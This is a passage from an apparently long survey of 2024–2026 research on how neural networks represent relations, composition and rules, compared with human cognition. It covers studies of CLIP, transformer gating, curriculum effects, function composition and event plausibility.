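A strict rule for sameness would work on any two vectors. To test how close CLIP comes to this, Lepori and colleagues replaced the colour (or shape) part of its representations of both objects with artificial values. If CLIP followed such a rule, it would answer "same" when the two values were identical and "different" when they were not.

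This worked best when the researchers made the new value by adding the values of two real objects, and fairly well when they averaged them. It had limited success when they drew each coordinate separately from its usual range, and it failed with completely random vectors. The network can therefore compare more than memorised colours, but only when the vectors resemble real ones. The researchers call this comparison "somewhat abstract", which seems right.

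The match-to-sample task allowed them to look for sameness itself. They trained a linear probe to read whether a pair matched, which gave one direction in the residual stream for "same" and another for "different". They then added the "different" direction to the vectors of a matching pair:

$$x' = x + d_{different}$$

In layer 5 of CLIP, this reliably made the network treat the pair as different, whatever the objects looked like. Adding the "same" direction to a pair that already matched had little effect. In later layers, the probe could still decode the relation almost perfectly, but changing the relation there no longer reliably changed the network's answer.

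The table compares the models. The percentages are for models trained on all 256 combinations, and the realistic images come from the identity task.

| Pretraining | Identity | Match-to-sample | Realistic images | Two stages | Swapping colour or shape | Changing "same" to "different" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 99.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% | clear | strong | works |
| DINOv2 | 99.5% | 98.2% | 48.0% | fairly clear | strong | works |
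| ImageNet labels | 97.5% | 89.3% | 53.0% | loose | weaker | works much less well |
| DINO | 95.6% | 87.7% | 50.9% | absent | weaker | works much less well |
| MAE | 98.0% | 93.4% | 52.4% | absent | weaker | works much less well |
| None | 80.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% | absent | weaker | not reported |

MAE scored 93.4% on match-to-sample without the two stages, so they are evidently not the only way to do well on familiar kinds of object. They also don't guarantee success on unfamiliar kinds, since DINOv2 went through both stages on the realistic images but scored no better than chance.

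Lepori and colleagues suspect that the amount of pretraining data matters more than the type of training, because CLIP and DINOv2 were pretrained on by far the most images (400 million and 142 million). The comparison includes too few models to separate the effect of the amount of data from the effects of their other differences.

### When one stage is missing

*Break It Down* had left open whether having separate parts helps a network handle new combinations. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned the models again, this time pairing each shape with only two colours. On match-to-sample with unseen pairings, CLIP scored 98.3% and DINOv2 94.7%, while the other pretrained models scored 84% to 85%. Models in which swaps of colour and shape worked better also generalised better, though this is again a correlation across only five or six models.

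The stronger evidence comes from changing how a network learns. The researchers trained transformers from scratch with two added goals. One targeted the perceptual stage, requiring half of each vector in layer 3 to encode shape and the other half colour. The other rewarded attention heads for attending within objects in some layers and between objects in later ones.

| Task | Extra training goals | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
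|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | none | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Identity | separate shape and colour | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Identity | staged attention | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Match-to-sample | none | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Match-to-sample | separate shape and colour | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Match-to-sample | staged attention | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Match-to-sample | both | 94.1% | 77.4% |

Either goal was enough for the identity task, but match-to-sample required both. A network can therefore fail at a relational task because it represents the objects badly or because it doesn't compare them properly, and fixing only one problem may not visibly improve its performance. The vision transformer that failed to learn the odd-one-out tasks in *Break It Down* could have had either problem.

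In further tests, match-to-sample accuracy fell to chance when attention between the objects in each pair was not encouraged, even with separate shape and colour. Accuracy fell only slightly when attention within objects was not encouraged.

The goal for shape and colour gave the network labels for both properties, which the ordinary task didn't provide, so some of the benefit may have come from the labels rather than from keeping the properties apart. A useful control would provide the same labels without requiring the network to keep shape and colour apart. The network with both goals remained well below CLIP on new combinations, so the extra goals didn't replace everything that pretraining provides.

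### Later work on visual relations

*Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports that convolutional networks can learn the relation through meta-learning, so pretraining on a huge collection of images may not be the only way to teach it to them. The failures of 2018 would then have as much to do with the networks' training as with their design.

Other researchers have moved on to models that handle both images and text. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) goes beyond a single direction for "same", extracting vectors that carry a relation between objects and using them to change how a model handles that relation. With fine-tuning, such vectors also helped solve analogies involving relations outside their training. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) argues that symbol processing emerges in vision-language models, and *Matching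 Object or Relation?* (2026) traces abstract reasoning inside them. Both cite the 2024 study, which used simple coloured shapes, so harder tests are still possible. Lepori and colleagues expect the perceptual and relational stages of real visual tasks to be orders of magnitude more complex.

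## 2024 to 2026: Comparing mechanisms with human memory and learning

Lepori and colleagues compared their vision transformers only loosely with the visual cortex. Other work at Brown, some of it involving the computational neuroscientist Michael Frank, tested networks against specific models and findings from research on people.

### Gates in working memory

Working memory holds a small amount of information while someone uses it, such as a phone number between reading and dialling it. In the account that Frank and others developed, gates control this memory. An input gate determines whether a new item is stored and at which "address", meaning a cluster of neurons in the prefrontal cortex. An output gate determines which address the brain reads when it has to respond. Circuits involving the basal ganglia and thalamus, deep inside the brain, operate the gates. An address can also stand for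 a role, much like Smolensky's role vectors.

Transformers have no such gates built in. Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, trained small transformers on a working memory task adapted from one that psychologists give to people, to see whether gates would emerge. The network keeps track of two registers, each holding one symbol. At each step, the network receives an instruction, a register and a symbol, and must indicate whether the symbol matches the one in that register. The instruction "store" then replaces the old symbol with the new one, while "ignore" leaves the register unchanged.

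| Step | Register 0 holds | Register 1 holds | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store, register 0, symbol 5 | 4 | 3 | different |
| Store, register 1, symbol 3 | 5 | 3 | same |
| Ignore, register 1, symbol 4 | 5 | 3 | different |
| Ignore, register 0, symbol 5 | 5 | 3 | same |

Both registers use the same symbols, so a symbol doesn't reveal which register it belongs to. Always answering "different" would be right about 66% of the time. The best shortcut the researchers tried was to answer "same" if any other step in the sequence stored that symbol in that register, which was right 80% of the time. A network with two layers, two attention heads in each and no feed-forward networks got every new sequence right.

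### Keys and queries as gates

Leaving out a scaling factor, an attention head at position *i* gives an earlier position *j* the weight

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m \leq i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m}}$$

where *q* is the query and *k* the key. Traylor and colleagues compare forming a key, which affects how easily later positions can find an item, to input gating. They compare forming a query, which affects what a position looks for, to output gating.

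The network's first layer gathered each step's instruction, register and symbol into one vector. The second layer mostly attended to the step that had last stored a symbol in the relevant register. Steps with "store" instructions received 86.8% of that layer's attention, and steps with "ignore" instructions received 0.4%.

The researchers used path patching to test whether the keys and queries caused this. When they changed a "store" to "ignore" only in the keys for that step, attention moved away from the step every time. Changing the register in the keys had the same effect, so the keys also carry the address. When they changed the register in the current query instead, the heads looked up the other register and the network compared the symbol with the one stored there. Changing the current instruction or symbol in the query did not affect attention.

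Every transformer has keys and queries, but a network can do the task quite well without gating. The researchers trained 20 more networks, and all scored at least 94% on the task. Three of the five with perfect scores quickly passed both patching tests, but many of the others failed, with success rates as low as 49%. The networks that learned to gate seem to have learned it suddenly. Frank and a colleague had reported a similarly sudden improvement in people who discovered a gating strategy.

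The comparison has limits. A closed input gate in the brain model keeps an item out of memory, but the transformer keeps an ignored symbol in the residual stream, with a key that the queries don't match. The transformer also doesn't overwrite old symbols, and Traylor and colleagues don't explain how the heads choose the latest stored symbol over earlier ones. They acknowledge that transformers are poor models of human sequence processing in this respect, because they can look back at everything. They compared the network with a theory of the brain, without using brain recordings or people's answers. They also didn't test new symbols or a third register, which would show whether the gates work for any content, as a symbolic variable should.

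### Blocked and shuffled practice

People sometimes learn better when related examples come in blocks, and sometimes when the examples are shuffled. In one study, blocking helped by 0.47 standard deviations when a simple rule defined the categories, while shuffling helped by 0.33 when the categories depended on a combination of features that was hard to put into words. Psychologists often explain such results with two learning systems, one that tests explicit rules and one that slowly accumulates associations. *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* traces this kind of division back to the 1940s, when Cattell distinguished fluid from crystallised intelligence.

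Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, propose that one network can produce both effects because it can learn both in context and by changing its weights. Their stimuli represented lines with eight possible lengths and eight orientations. In the rule-like version, one feature determined the category, so short lines might be A and long ones B. In the rotated version, the category boundary ran diagonally, so both features mattered. The network received 32 of the 64 lines as examples, either one category at a time or shuffled.

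The table gives accuracies from an earlier version of the paper, *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (2024).

| Kind of learning | Lines tested | Rule-like, blocked | Rule-like, shuffled | Rotated, blocked | Rotated, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In weights only | studied | 50.0% | 100% | 50.0% | 97.9% |
| In context only | new | 99.1% | 88.9% | 70.9% | 62.8% |
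| Both | studied | – | – | 61.8% | 100% |

A network that learned only in its weights did badly when examples came in blocks because of catastrophic forgetting. While learning one block, it overwrote what it had learned from the previous one. The researchers gave a network the ability to learn in context by first training it on 12,000 other categorisation tasks. It could then learn a new rule with its weights frozen, and did better when the examples were in blocks. In-context learning often failed on the rotated task. When the researchers let the weights change, these errors led to more in-weights learning, which worked better when the examples were shuffled.

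A single network therefore shows the human pattern, but in two different measurements. Blocking helped on new lines before the weights changed, and shuffling helped on studied lines after further training. When the network continued training on the rule-like task with shuffled examples, it quickly caught up. The advantage of blocking also came from the researchers' choice of training data, since all 12,000 tasks had simple rules and blocked examples. Russin and colleagues acknowledge this, and their main claim is about how the two kinds of learning interact once a network has both.

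### Blue alligators

Another experiment tested compositionality directly. In the human version, people learned where coloured animals belonged on a five-by-five grid, where the colour determined one coordinate and the animal the other. They studied one full row and one full column, or 9 of the 25 combinations, which is enough to work out the rest. If everything blue is in column 3 and every alligator is in row 2, a blue alligator must be at (3, 2). When the examples were blocked, 47 of 58 people (81%) generalised to new combinations, compared with 36 of 60 (60%) when they were shuffled.

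Networks that learned only in their weights could memorise the nine examples when they were shuffled, but failed on the other 16 combinations in every condition. After training on many similar tasks, a network that learned in context was nearly perfect on new combinations when the examples were blocked. The same architecture can therefore fail or succeed at composition depending on how it learns, which complicates any general claim that neural networks can't do it.

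The network had practised thousands of grids with the same structure, so it had many chances to learn that colour and animal are separate dimensions. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had no such training, but they also generalised well, did better with blocked examples, and did poorly when the researchers rotated the grid so that each feature affected both coordinates. Russin and colleagues suggest that ordinary text may teach a model to expect related examples to appear together, but they did not test this.

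### Flexibility against retention

The two kinds of learning compete because in-weights learning depends on errors. Let *p* be the probability that the network gives the right answer, and *z* the score from which it calculates that probability. With the usual loss, *L* = −log *p*, the signal that changes the weights starts from

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = -(1 - p)$$

If *p* is 0.5, this has a size of 0.5. If the network has already worked out the answer from context and *p* is 0.99, the size is 0.01, which drives very little further change in the weights.

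Russin and colleagues tested this by randomly blocking attention to some of the examples in the input, as a rough equivalent of overloading working memory. The networks generalised less well from a few examples and learned more slowly. But their extra errors produced more in-weights learning, and the networks later remembered the studied examples better when the input contained no examples.

Earlier studies of people had found a similar trade-off. People learned faster when they had fewer items to keep in mind, but they retained less afterwards, and EEG recordings showed weaker signs of prediction error. Frank explains in Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025) that errors prompt the brain to update long-term memory, while error-free learning in context increases flexibility without engaging long-term memory in the same way.

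This trade-off is stronger evidence than the advantage of blocking because the researchers did not train the networks to show it. It is also fairly predictable, because any learner that changes its weights in response to errors will store less if something else prevents the errors. Russin and colleagues say the principle should apply to any network architecture. The result supports a principle that brains and networks may share, but it gives little reason to think brains implement it the way transformers do.

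The work is also relevant to a debate about whether people have one system for learning categories or several. A single network can produce effects that psychologists had taken as evidence for separate systems. There is some evidence that children have particular trouble with rule-based categories but can match adults when categories depend on overall resemblance. This is consistent with how the networks learn, since they can learn by updating their weights from the start but need experience before they learn well in context.

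### Forgetting word vectors on purpose

You can tell from its position that "gluck" is a noun in "the gluck is wug", even if you don't know the word. A symbolic rule should work like this for any word in the right position. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) calls the equivalent ability in a network structural in-context learning. It has to work even when a word's embedding, the vector the network starts from, is random and carries no information.

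They examined copies of BERT saved at different points in training. In sentences like the one about the gluck, a probe for nouns and adjectives did well on random embeddings early in training but fell to chance by the end. When familiar words were in the wrong places, as in "the happy is dog", the later models relied more on the word and less on its position. Training had made BERT better at language but less able to apply a pattern to arbitrary content. CLIP's comparison of objects had likewise failed with completely random vectors.

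A smaller artificial language gave the researchers more control. A network had to classify a word as a noun or an adjective, from memory or from context, and then copy words in an order that depended on the class. In the main experiments, 10% of the words could be either a noun or an adjective. When no words were ambiguous, the network never learned to use context. Lovering and colleagues had found a similar result with fine-tuning.

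To preserve the structural ability, the researchers used active forgetting, an existing method that periodically replaces all the embeddings with new random ones, in this case every 1,000 training steps. The network could no longer rely on what it had memorised about each word, and became nearly perfect on words it had never seen. But it lost the benefits of memorising common words. The researchers addressed this with temporary forgetting, which resets the embeddings only during the first part of training. The network then used memory for common words and context for rare or new ones, and the length of the forgetting period roughly controlled the balance. A standard method of keeping weights small, which earlier work had used to preserve ordinary in-context learning, did not preserve structural in-context learning.

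Anand and colleagues used a gentler version of the method on an already pretrained model, GPT-2 Large. They fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps, replacing the embeddings of about 10% of the tokens with random ones at each step and then restoring the originals. This made the model much better at simple syllogisms containing an unfamiliar word, while ordinary fine-tuning did not. They present this as a proof of concept and have not tested the method in large-scale pretraining.

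Their title refers to the psychological theory of fast, automatic thinking and slower, more flexible thinking, but they call the analogy loose and did not test people. The experiments are more useful as evidence about how a network develops symbol-like abilities. Russin and colleagues showed that success in context can suppress learning in the weights, whereas in these experiments information memorised in the weights gradually replaces a more general in-context method.

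### Analogies between words and symbols

Other studies compared the answers of people and language models without looking inside the models. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues, 2024) used analogies between words and strings of characters. If "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, then "oval" should go with c c. In a harder puzzle, "horse" goes with four asterisks, "chicken" with two exclamation marks and "ant" with six. The solver has to notice that the number of characters matches the number of legs and that asterisks mark mammals, so "human" gets two asterisks. Existing theories of analogy have trouble explaining how people find the relevant features of familiar concepts like these.

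The researchers tested 194 people, mostly Brown undergraduates, and seven models. Each person answered four questions of one type. On the basic puzzles, the smallest model, Pythia-12B, gave none of the expected answers, while GPT-3 gave about half. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-405B did not differ significantly from people. This doesn't establish that they were equally good, because only 18 people took that test. The statistical model's coefficient for GPT-4 was −0.77, and

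$$e^{-0.77} \approx 0.46$$

so its estimated odds of giving the expected answer were less than half of people's.

Changes to the puzzles revealed clearer differences:

- Scrambling the order of the lines lowered all three models' scores but had little effect on people.
- Adding an irrelevant line lowered the scores of people and models by about the same amount, roughly 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.
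- Replacing the words with unrelated ones, such as "banana" and "fireplace", lowered people's scores by about 0.15, compared with about 0.5 for Claude 3 and 0.6 for GPT-4.

The results with unrelated words are especially informative because the symbols alone were enough to find the pattern. With no words, people and GPT-4 scored about 0.9 and Claude 3 about 0.8. People apparently noticed that the unrelated words were useless and ignored them, but the models did not. However, only 14 people saw unrelated words, eight with the lines in the usual order and six with the lines scrambled.

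In another version, solvers needed the words as well as the symbols. For example, if "torso" is V, "shirt" is V # V and "head" is M, then "hat" should be M # M, but other lines made several answers plausible from the symbols alone. People and Claude 3 scored about 0.7, while GPT-4 and Llama scored about 0.35, not far above the 0.25 expected from using only the symbols. Two models with similar scores on the basic puzzles can therefore score very differently when they also need the words.

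On the puzzles about features such as legs, the best model did at least as well as people in every condition, and better when two features mattered at once. Musker and colleagues conclude that language models may offer a "how-possibly" explanation, showing one way such reasoning could arise, but probably not a "how-actually" explanation of how people do it. These models are now several generations old, and the researchers expected larger models to narrow the gap, so the differences they found may no longer hold.

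### Learning what "wudsy" means

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) make a stronger claim about how well language models fit human behaviour. They adapted a 2016 experiment by Piantadosi and colleagues in which people learned invented adjectives. Participants saw one to five objects at a time, which varied in size, colour and shape. They chose the ones they thought were "wudsy" and then saw the right answers. The rule for each adjective could be simple, such as "blue", or combine features, such as "blue or small, but not both". Some rules depended on the other objects in the set, such as "the only medium-sized object". The language models received descriptions like "medium blue rectangle" instead of pictures.

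The best existing models of people's learning on this task used a probabilistic language of thought. Such a model starts with logical operations such as "and", "or" and "not", combines them into possible rules and scores each rule against the examples:

$$P(rule \mid examples) \propto P(examples \mid rule)\, P(rule)$$

If a small red circle turns out not to be wudsy, for example, the rule "blue or small" becomes less probable. Nobody builds these operations or this calculation into a language model, but Loo and colleagues found across four experiments that language models fit human behaviour at least as well as the probabilistic models did.

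Loo and colleagues also found that the two kinds of model make different predictions about which rules people infer and use. This matters for the dispute over "mere implementation", because a language model that only implemented the probabilistic theory should make the same predictions. They suggest that the networks may have learned operations that resemble logical ones but apply to fewer cases or depend partly on what they combine. Since people's reasoning often depends on content too, this could be an advantage in a model of the mind.

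The evidence is behavioural, though, and Pavlick had argued in 2023 that the debate should be about how models work inside. A close fit to people's answers makes such operations worth looking for, but doesn't show that they exist. Language models also learn from an enormous amount of text written by people who already use words such as "and" and "not". Their success shows that general-purpose learning can produce this behaviour from such data, but not whether a child could learn the same way.

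### When different mechanisms produce the same curve

Serre and Pavlick (2025) argue in *From Prediction to Understanding*, published in *Neuron*, that a model can accurately predict data about the brain without explaining it, and that an explanation has to connect the model's computations to the mechanisms behind neural activity and cognition. Bowers had made a similar complaint about models of vision. The work on blocked practice partly meets his demand for controlled experiments, because researchers changed the order of examples for both people and networks.

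Even so, people and transformers may show the same effect for different reasons. Russin and colleagues list several earlier models that also learn better from blocks. One has a gating mechanism and a tendency to hold on to information, while others use Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. In the transformers, the effect came from the training data. In people, it may depend on the brain's architecture, including its limited working memory, but the researchers say their experiments can't settle this.

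The gating study, by contrast, identifies a mechanism through interventions but doesn't compare the network's mistakes or learning speed with those of people doing the same task. Researchers could combine the two approaches by finding the components that a network uses to learn from blocked examples, disrupting them, and checking whether the resulting errors resemble those of people with an overloaded working memory.

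Researchers elsewhere are also testing cognitive theories inside models. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues tested global workspace theory, which proposes that the brain makes selected information available to many specialised processes at once.

Russin and colleagues also predicted that people would learn better from shuffled examples than from blocked ones on the rotated grid of coloured animals, which nobody had yet tested in people. If the prediction holds, it would be better evidence than matching results the researchers already knew, although other models with error-driven learning might predict the same thing.

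## 2025 to 2026: Function composition and event plausibility in larger language models

Merullo and colleagues studied single-step tasks in GPT-2. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested whether larger models solve two-step tasks one step at a time.

### Two steps, one answer

Each of their tasks applies a function *f* to an input *x*, and then a function *g* to the result:

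$$x \to f(x) \to g(f(x))$$

For the book *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, *f* gives the author, John Boyne, and *g* gives his birth year, 1971. The prompt contains ten solved examples, each pairing a book with a year, followed by a new book, and never mentions authors. The 18 tasks also include facts about films, parks and companies, opposites translated into another language ("bogus" becomes "authentic", then "auténtico"), and arithmetic such as adding 100 and doubling.

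The researchers tested each step separately as well. A study of GPT-3 by Press and colleagues had found in 2022 that models often know both steps but can't combine them, and named this the compositionality gap. As a share of the examples where a model gets every step right, it is

$$gap = 1 - \frac{N(\text{every step and the full task right})}{N(\text{every step right})}$$

For Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. The table shows how the gap changed on four of these tasks with larger models and with reasoning models, which can write out intermediate steps before answering.

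| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Size helped less and less. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters did no better than the version with 70 billion.

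Some of the gap probably comes from models failing to work out the task. A list of songs paired with years looks at first like release dates, and nothing in the prompt explains that the years are the singers' birth years. When the researchers added instructions such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as models grew, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing it.

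### Looking for the intermediate answer

A model that composes the two functions should represent John Boyne before it represents 1971. To look for such intermediate answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick used the technique that had shown "Poland" turning into "Warsaw" in GPT-2, which converts the residual stream into a ranking of words after every layer. The score for an intermediate answer *z* at layer ℓ is

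$$RR_\ell(z) = \max_p \frac{1}{\text{rank}_{\ell,p}(z)}$$

where *p* runs over the positions from the start of the input to the end of the prompt. The score is 1 if *z* is the top word at any of these positions, and 0.1 if it never ranks higher than tenth. The highest score in any layer measures how strongly the intermediate answer appears.

The main analysis covers examples where the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 got every step and the full task right. Six tasks had fewer than ten such examples, so the analysis includes only the other 12.

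The model answered by two routes, which Khandelwal and Pavlick call compositional and direct. When it translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite nearly always appeared first, but when it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name almost never appeared. In 82% of all examples, the intermediate answer's score was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Scores were spread more evenly when the task was to add 100 to a number and double the result, and changing the 100 to 10 changed how clearly the intermediate number appeared.

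The compositional route was not much more accurate. Across tasks, the strength of the intermediate answer explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy. Intermediate answers often appeared even when the final answer was wrong.

### Does the model use what appears?

To test whether the intermediate result plays a causal role, the researchers patched activations between tasks that share a first step. Suppose one prompt requires the opposite of "bogus" in Spanish, and another requires the opposite of "philosophical" in German. The researchers would insert the activation where "practical" is most visible in the German run into the Spanish run. If the later layers translate whatever opposite they receive, the answer should change to "práctico".

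On average, such patches lowered the original answer's score by 0.95 but raised the new Spanish answer's by only 0.20. The German answer's score rose by 0.24, so the patch also carried some information about the other task. These results support a causal role for the opposite, although the patch suppressed the old answer much more than it promoted the new one. The effects were smaller for tasks about companies. For arithmetic, the patch may have carried only the other prompt's final answer.

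The absence of an intermediate answer is harder to interpret. The method tracks only the first token of each answer, which for the director of *Cape Fear* is "Martin". A model could represent Martin Scorsese without making "Martin" a likely output. Years pose a related problem because Llama 3 normally splits 1942 into "194" and "2", and the analysis covers only the pass that produces "194". The model might predict the decade from the film and use the director only for the last digit. Khandelwal and Pavlick acknowledge that their tools can decode only part of what a model represents, though another decoding method gave broadly similar results.

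### How word vectors predict the route

Khandelwal and Pavlick suspected that the model takes the direct route when a task resembles word-vector arithmetic, with one fixed shift *b* leading from every input to its answer:

$$u_{g(f(x))} \approx e_x + b$$

Here $e_x$ is the average of the input tokens' vectors before the first layer, and *u* is the vector the model uses to score the answer's first token after the last layer. They estimated *b* from 100 examples of each task, then used the remaining examples to measure how closely the shifted vectors pointed towards the right answers.

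The intermediate answer appeared less in tasks that the shift fitted better. The fit explained 65% of the variation between tasks in the main model, and an average of 66% across five models from the Llama 3 and OLMo families. With the other decoding method, it explained only 30%.

The shift can't be how the model finds a birth year. For *Cape Fear*, $e_x$ is the average of the vectors for the title's words, which can't contain much about when the director was born. The fit may reflect the type of answer. If the vectors for years are all similar, a shift towards the average year will land fairly close to every one of them, whereas the vectors for Spanish words point in many directions. Checking whether the shifted vector is closer to the right year than to other years would help test this explanation.

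### What this does to the claim that networks decompose tasks

*Break It Down* found that many networks handled subroutines in separate parts of their weights. The newer results make it hard to generalize that finding to trained networks as a whole, because a single model seems to break up some tasks but not others with the same formal structure. The results don't refute structural compositionality, because a model could look up directors and birth years with separate weights and pass the director along in a form that the decoding method misses.

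The wording of the prompt may also influence which route the model takes. Yang and colleagues and Biran and colleagues had used prompts that named both steps, as in "the mother of the singer of...". Khandelwal and Pavlick mostly avoided such wording because it might encourage the model to compose.

Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model's primitives, the units it doesn't break down further, are whatever it represents well after training, and that it composes only to handle the rest. The birth year of a film's director could then be a primitive for Llama 3, much as "kick the bucket" is for an English speaker. The idea is attractive but loses much of what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted from constituents. A model that has looked up the director can combine that result with any other information it has about directors, whereas a direct link from films to directors' birth years doesn't help it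 find the director's nationality. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect the compositional route to generalise better for this reason, but they did not test it.

### From probable to inconceivable

A sentence also has to combine its parts, and some combinations describe events that couldn't happen. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" contain the same words, but only one makes sense. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, studied how models represent such differences, using four categories from research on people:

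- Probable events are possible and common, such as chilling a drink with ice.
- Improbable events are possible but uncommon, such as chilling a drink with snow.
- Impossible events break a law of nature, such as chilling a drink with fire.
- Inconceivable events involve a conceptual mistake, such as chilling a drink with yesterday.

Earlier studies had cast doubt on whether language models can tell these apart, because the probability a model gives a sentence depends on many things besides plausibility, including how closely related its words are. For instance, "the scientific research was funded by the microscope" contains closely related words but makes no sense, while "funded by the traveler" is odd but possible.

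Lepori and colleagues looked for the categories inside the models instead. They took pairs of sentences that differed in one phrase, such as baking a cake inside a freezer (impossible) or inside a sigh (inconceivable), and recorded the activation at the final full stop, $r^+$ for one category and $r^-$ for the other. The average difference over *n* pairs is the modal difference vector:

$$v = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(r_i^+ - r_i^-\right)$$

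In a new pair, the sentence whose activation has the larger dot product with *v* should belong to the first category. The researchers built one vector for each pair of categories, chose the layer by cross-validation, and then tested the vectors on three other datasets.

In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, the vectors matched or outperformed sentence probability on every distinction in the new datasets. They also did well on the pairs with the same words in a different order and the pairs like the microscope and the traveler, where sentence probability was systematically misleading. The vectors did worse in the six smaller models, including all four sizes of GPT-2, and sentence probability was better there at separating probable events from inconceivable ones.

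Models first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. This order held as model size increased, from earlier to later layers, and over the training of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Young children also have trouble telling improbable events from impossible ones. However, many learning systems pick up coarse distinctions before fine ones, so the similarity is only weak evidence that models and children learn the same way.

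### Predicting people's disagreements

People don't always agree on what is possible, so the researchers also tried to predict how people's answers would divide. They measured each sentence's activation along three of the vectors and used the results to train a simple statistical model, which they tested on sentences left out of the training. The table shows examples for Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters.

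| Someone is about to... | People who called it possible | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The vectors routinely predicted three sets of human judgements better than the alternatives did. Sentence probability was at a disadvantage because it gave one number per sentence, while the vectors gave three. But random directions and the main directions of variation in the activations also gave three numbers per sentence, and they predicted the judgements less well than the vectors.

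The researchers then compared the vectors with people's ratings of other properties. The vector separating probable from improbable events tracked how likely people thought an event was. The vector separating impossible from inconceivable events mainly tracked how easy a sentence was to picture and whether it brought physical objects or places to mind. Lepori and colleagues propose that people may use imagination to tell the impossible from the inconceivable, which experiments on people could test.

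That vector may, however, partly measure how abstract a sentence's words are. The inconceivable sentences used to build it put abstract things where concrete ones belong, like the sigh in place of an oven, and abstract things are hard to picture even in sensible sentences. None of the three new datasets contained both impossible and inconceivable sentences, so they could not be used to test this.

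Preliminary evidence suggests that the vectors affect the models' behaviour. Adding them to the activations of two models made the continuations less plausible, in the expected order. After "Someone fed the child with a", Gemma 2 normally continued with words such as "spoon". Pushing it towards the impossible produced "snake" and "video game", and pushing it towards the inconceivable produced "smile". The continuations didn't always fit the intended category. One that was meant to be impossible described measuring furniture with a laser. The researchers compared the results only with unaltered models, so they still need to show that an arbitrary vector of the same size wouldn't have a similar effect.

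### Tuning only the input layer

In these studies, models did better than their outputs alone suggested. *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?* (Yun, Sun and Pavlick, 2025) makes a related argument about reasoning tests. It responds to Gendron and colleagues, who concluded in *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) that models do badly because they can't recognise new abstract patterns, and suspected that such models lack something fundamental for humanlike thought.

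Yun and colleagues repeated the tests on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and also found low scores. On ACRE, where the model has to work out which objects switch on a light, it was right 26.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. On RAVEN, which requires completing a pattern of shapes, it scored 12.9%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

They then trained only the input layer, which gives each token its starting vector. On text versions of ACRE and RAVEN, this model did about as well as a fully fine-tuned one, which could solve both perfectly. Scores on ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, stayed low, possibly because most of its examples were extremely long.

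The approach also worked with pictures. The researchers trained a small image encoder from scratch and connected it to the frozen language model. On ACRE, average accuracy was 93.2% when the encoder received each object as a separate crop and 75.1% when it received whole pictures. With crops, the network doesn't have to pick out the objects itself. With written captions and no training, average accuracy was about 27%. On MEWL, a test of learning new words from pictures, the version with crops averaged 69.8% but did no better than guessing on words for spatial relations.

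An input layer gives a token the same vector whatever surrounds it, so it can't compare one example with another. The frozen layers must have made that comparison, which is good evidence that they can do more than the original scores suggested. But the new vectors might make the frozen layers compute something they never compute on ordinary text, and Yun and colleagues accept that tuning may add some task-specific processing. A frozen network with random weights would be a useful control, for the same reason as in the experiments with masks.

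The input layer also learned something fairly specific. After tuning on one type of RAVEN puzzle, the model needed only 80 examples of a harder type to compete with a model tuned on all 8,000. But tuning first on puzzles with randomly shuffled answers helped nearly as much. Shuffled answers contain no logic to learn, so most of the benefit must have come from adapting to the words in the puzzles.

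### Should a reasoner need tuning?

Yun and colleagues argue that needing a particular input format doesn't show that a system lacks abstraction. For example, a 1990s program might apply logical rules written in the Prolog language. Those rules are abstract even though the program couldn't read them in Python.

They also draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's thermostat example. You can connect a thermostat's control mechanism to a water tank or a train, and it will regulate the water level or the speed just as well. A system with more detailed perception and behaviour is much harder to reconnect this way because it has adapted to its surroundings. So performance without any adaptation is the wrong test if researchers care about abstract reasoning as a sign of humanlike intelligence, but a sensible one if they want a system that can be used for many purposes with little extra work. Yun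 and colleagues think researchers should decide which of these they care about before asking whether language models are abstract reasoners.

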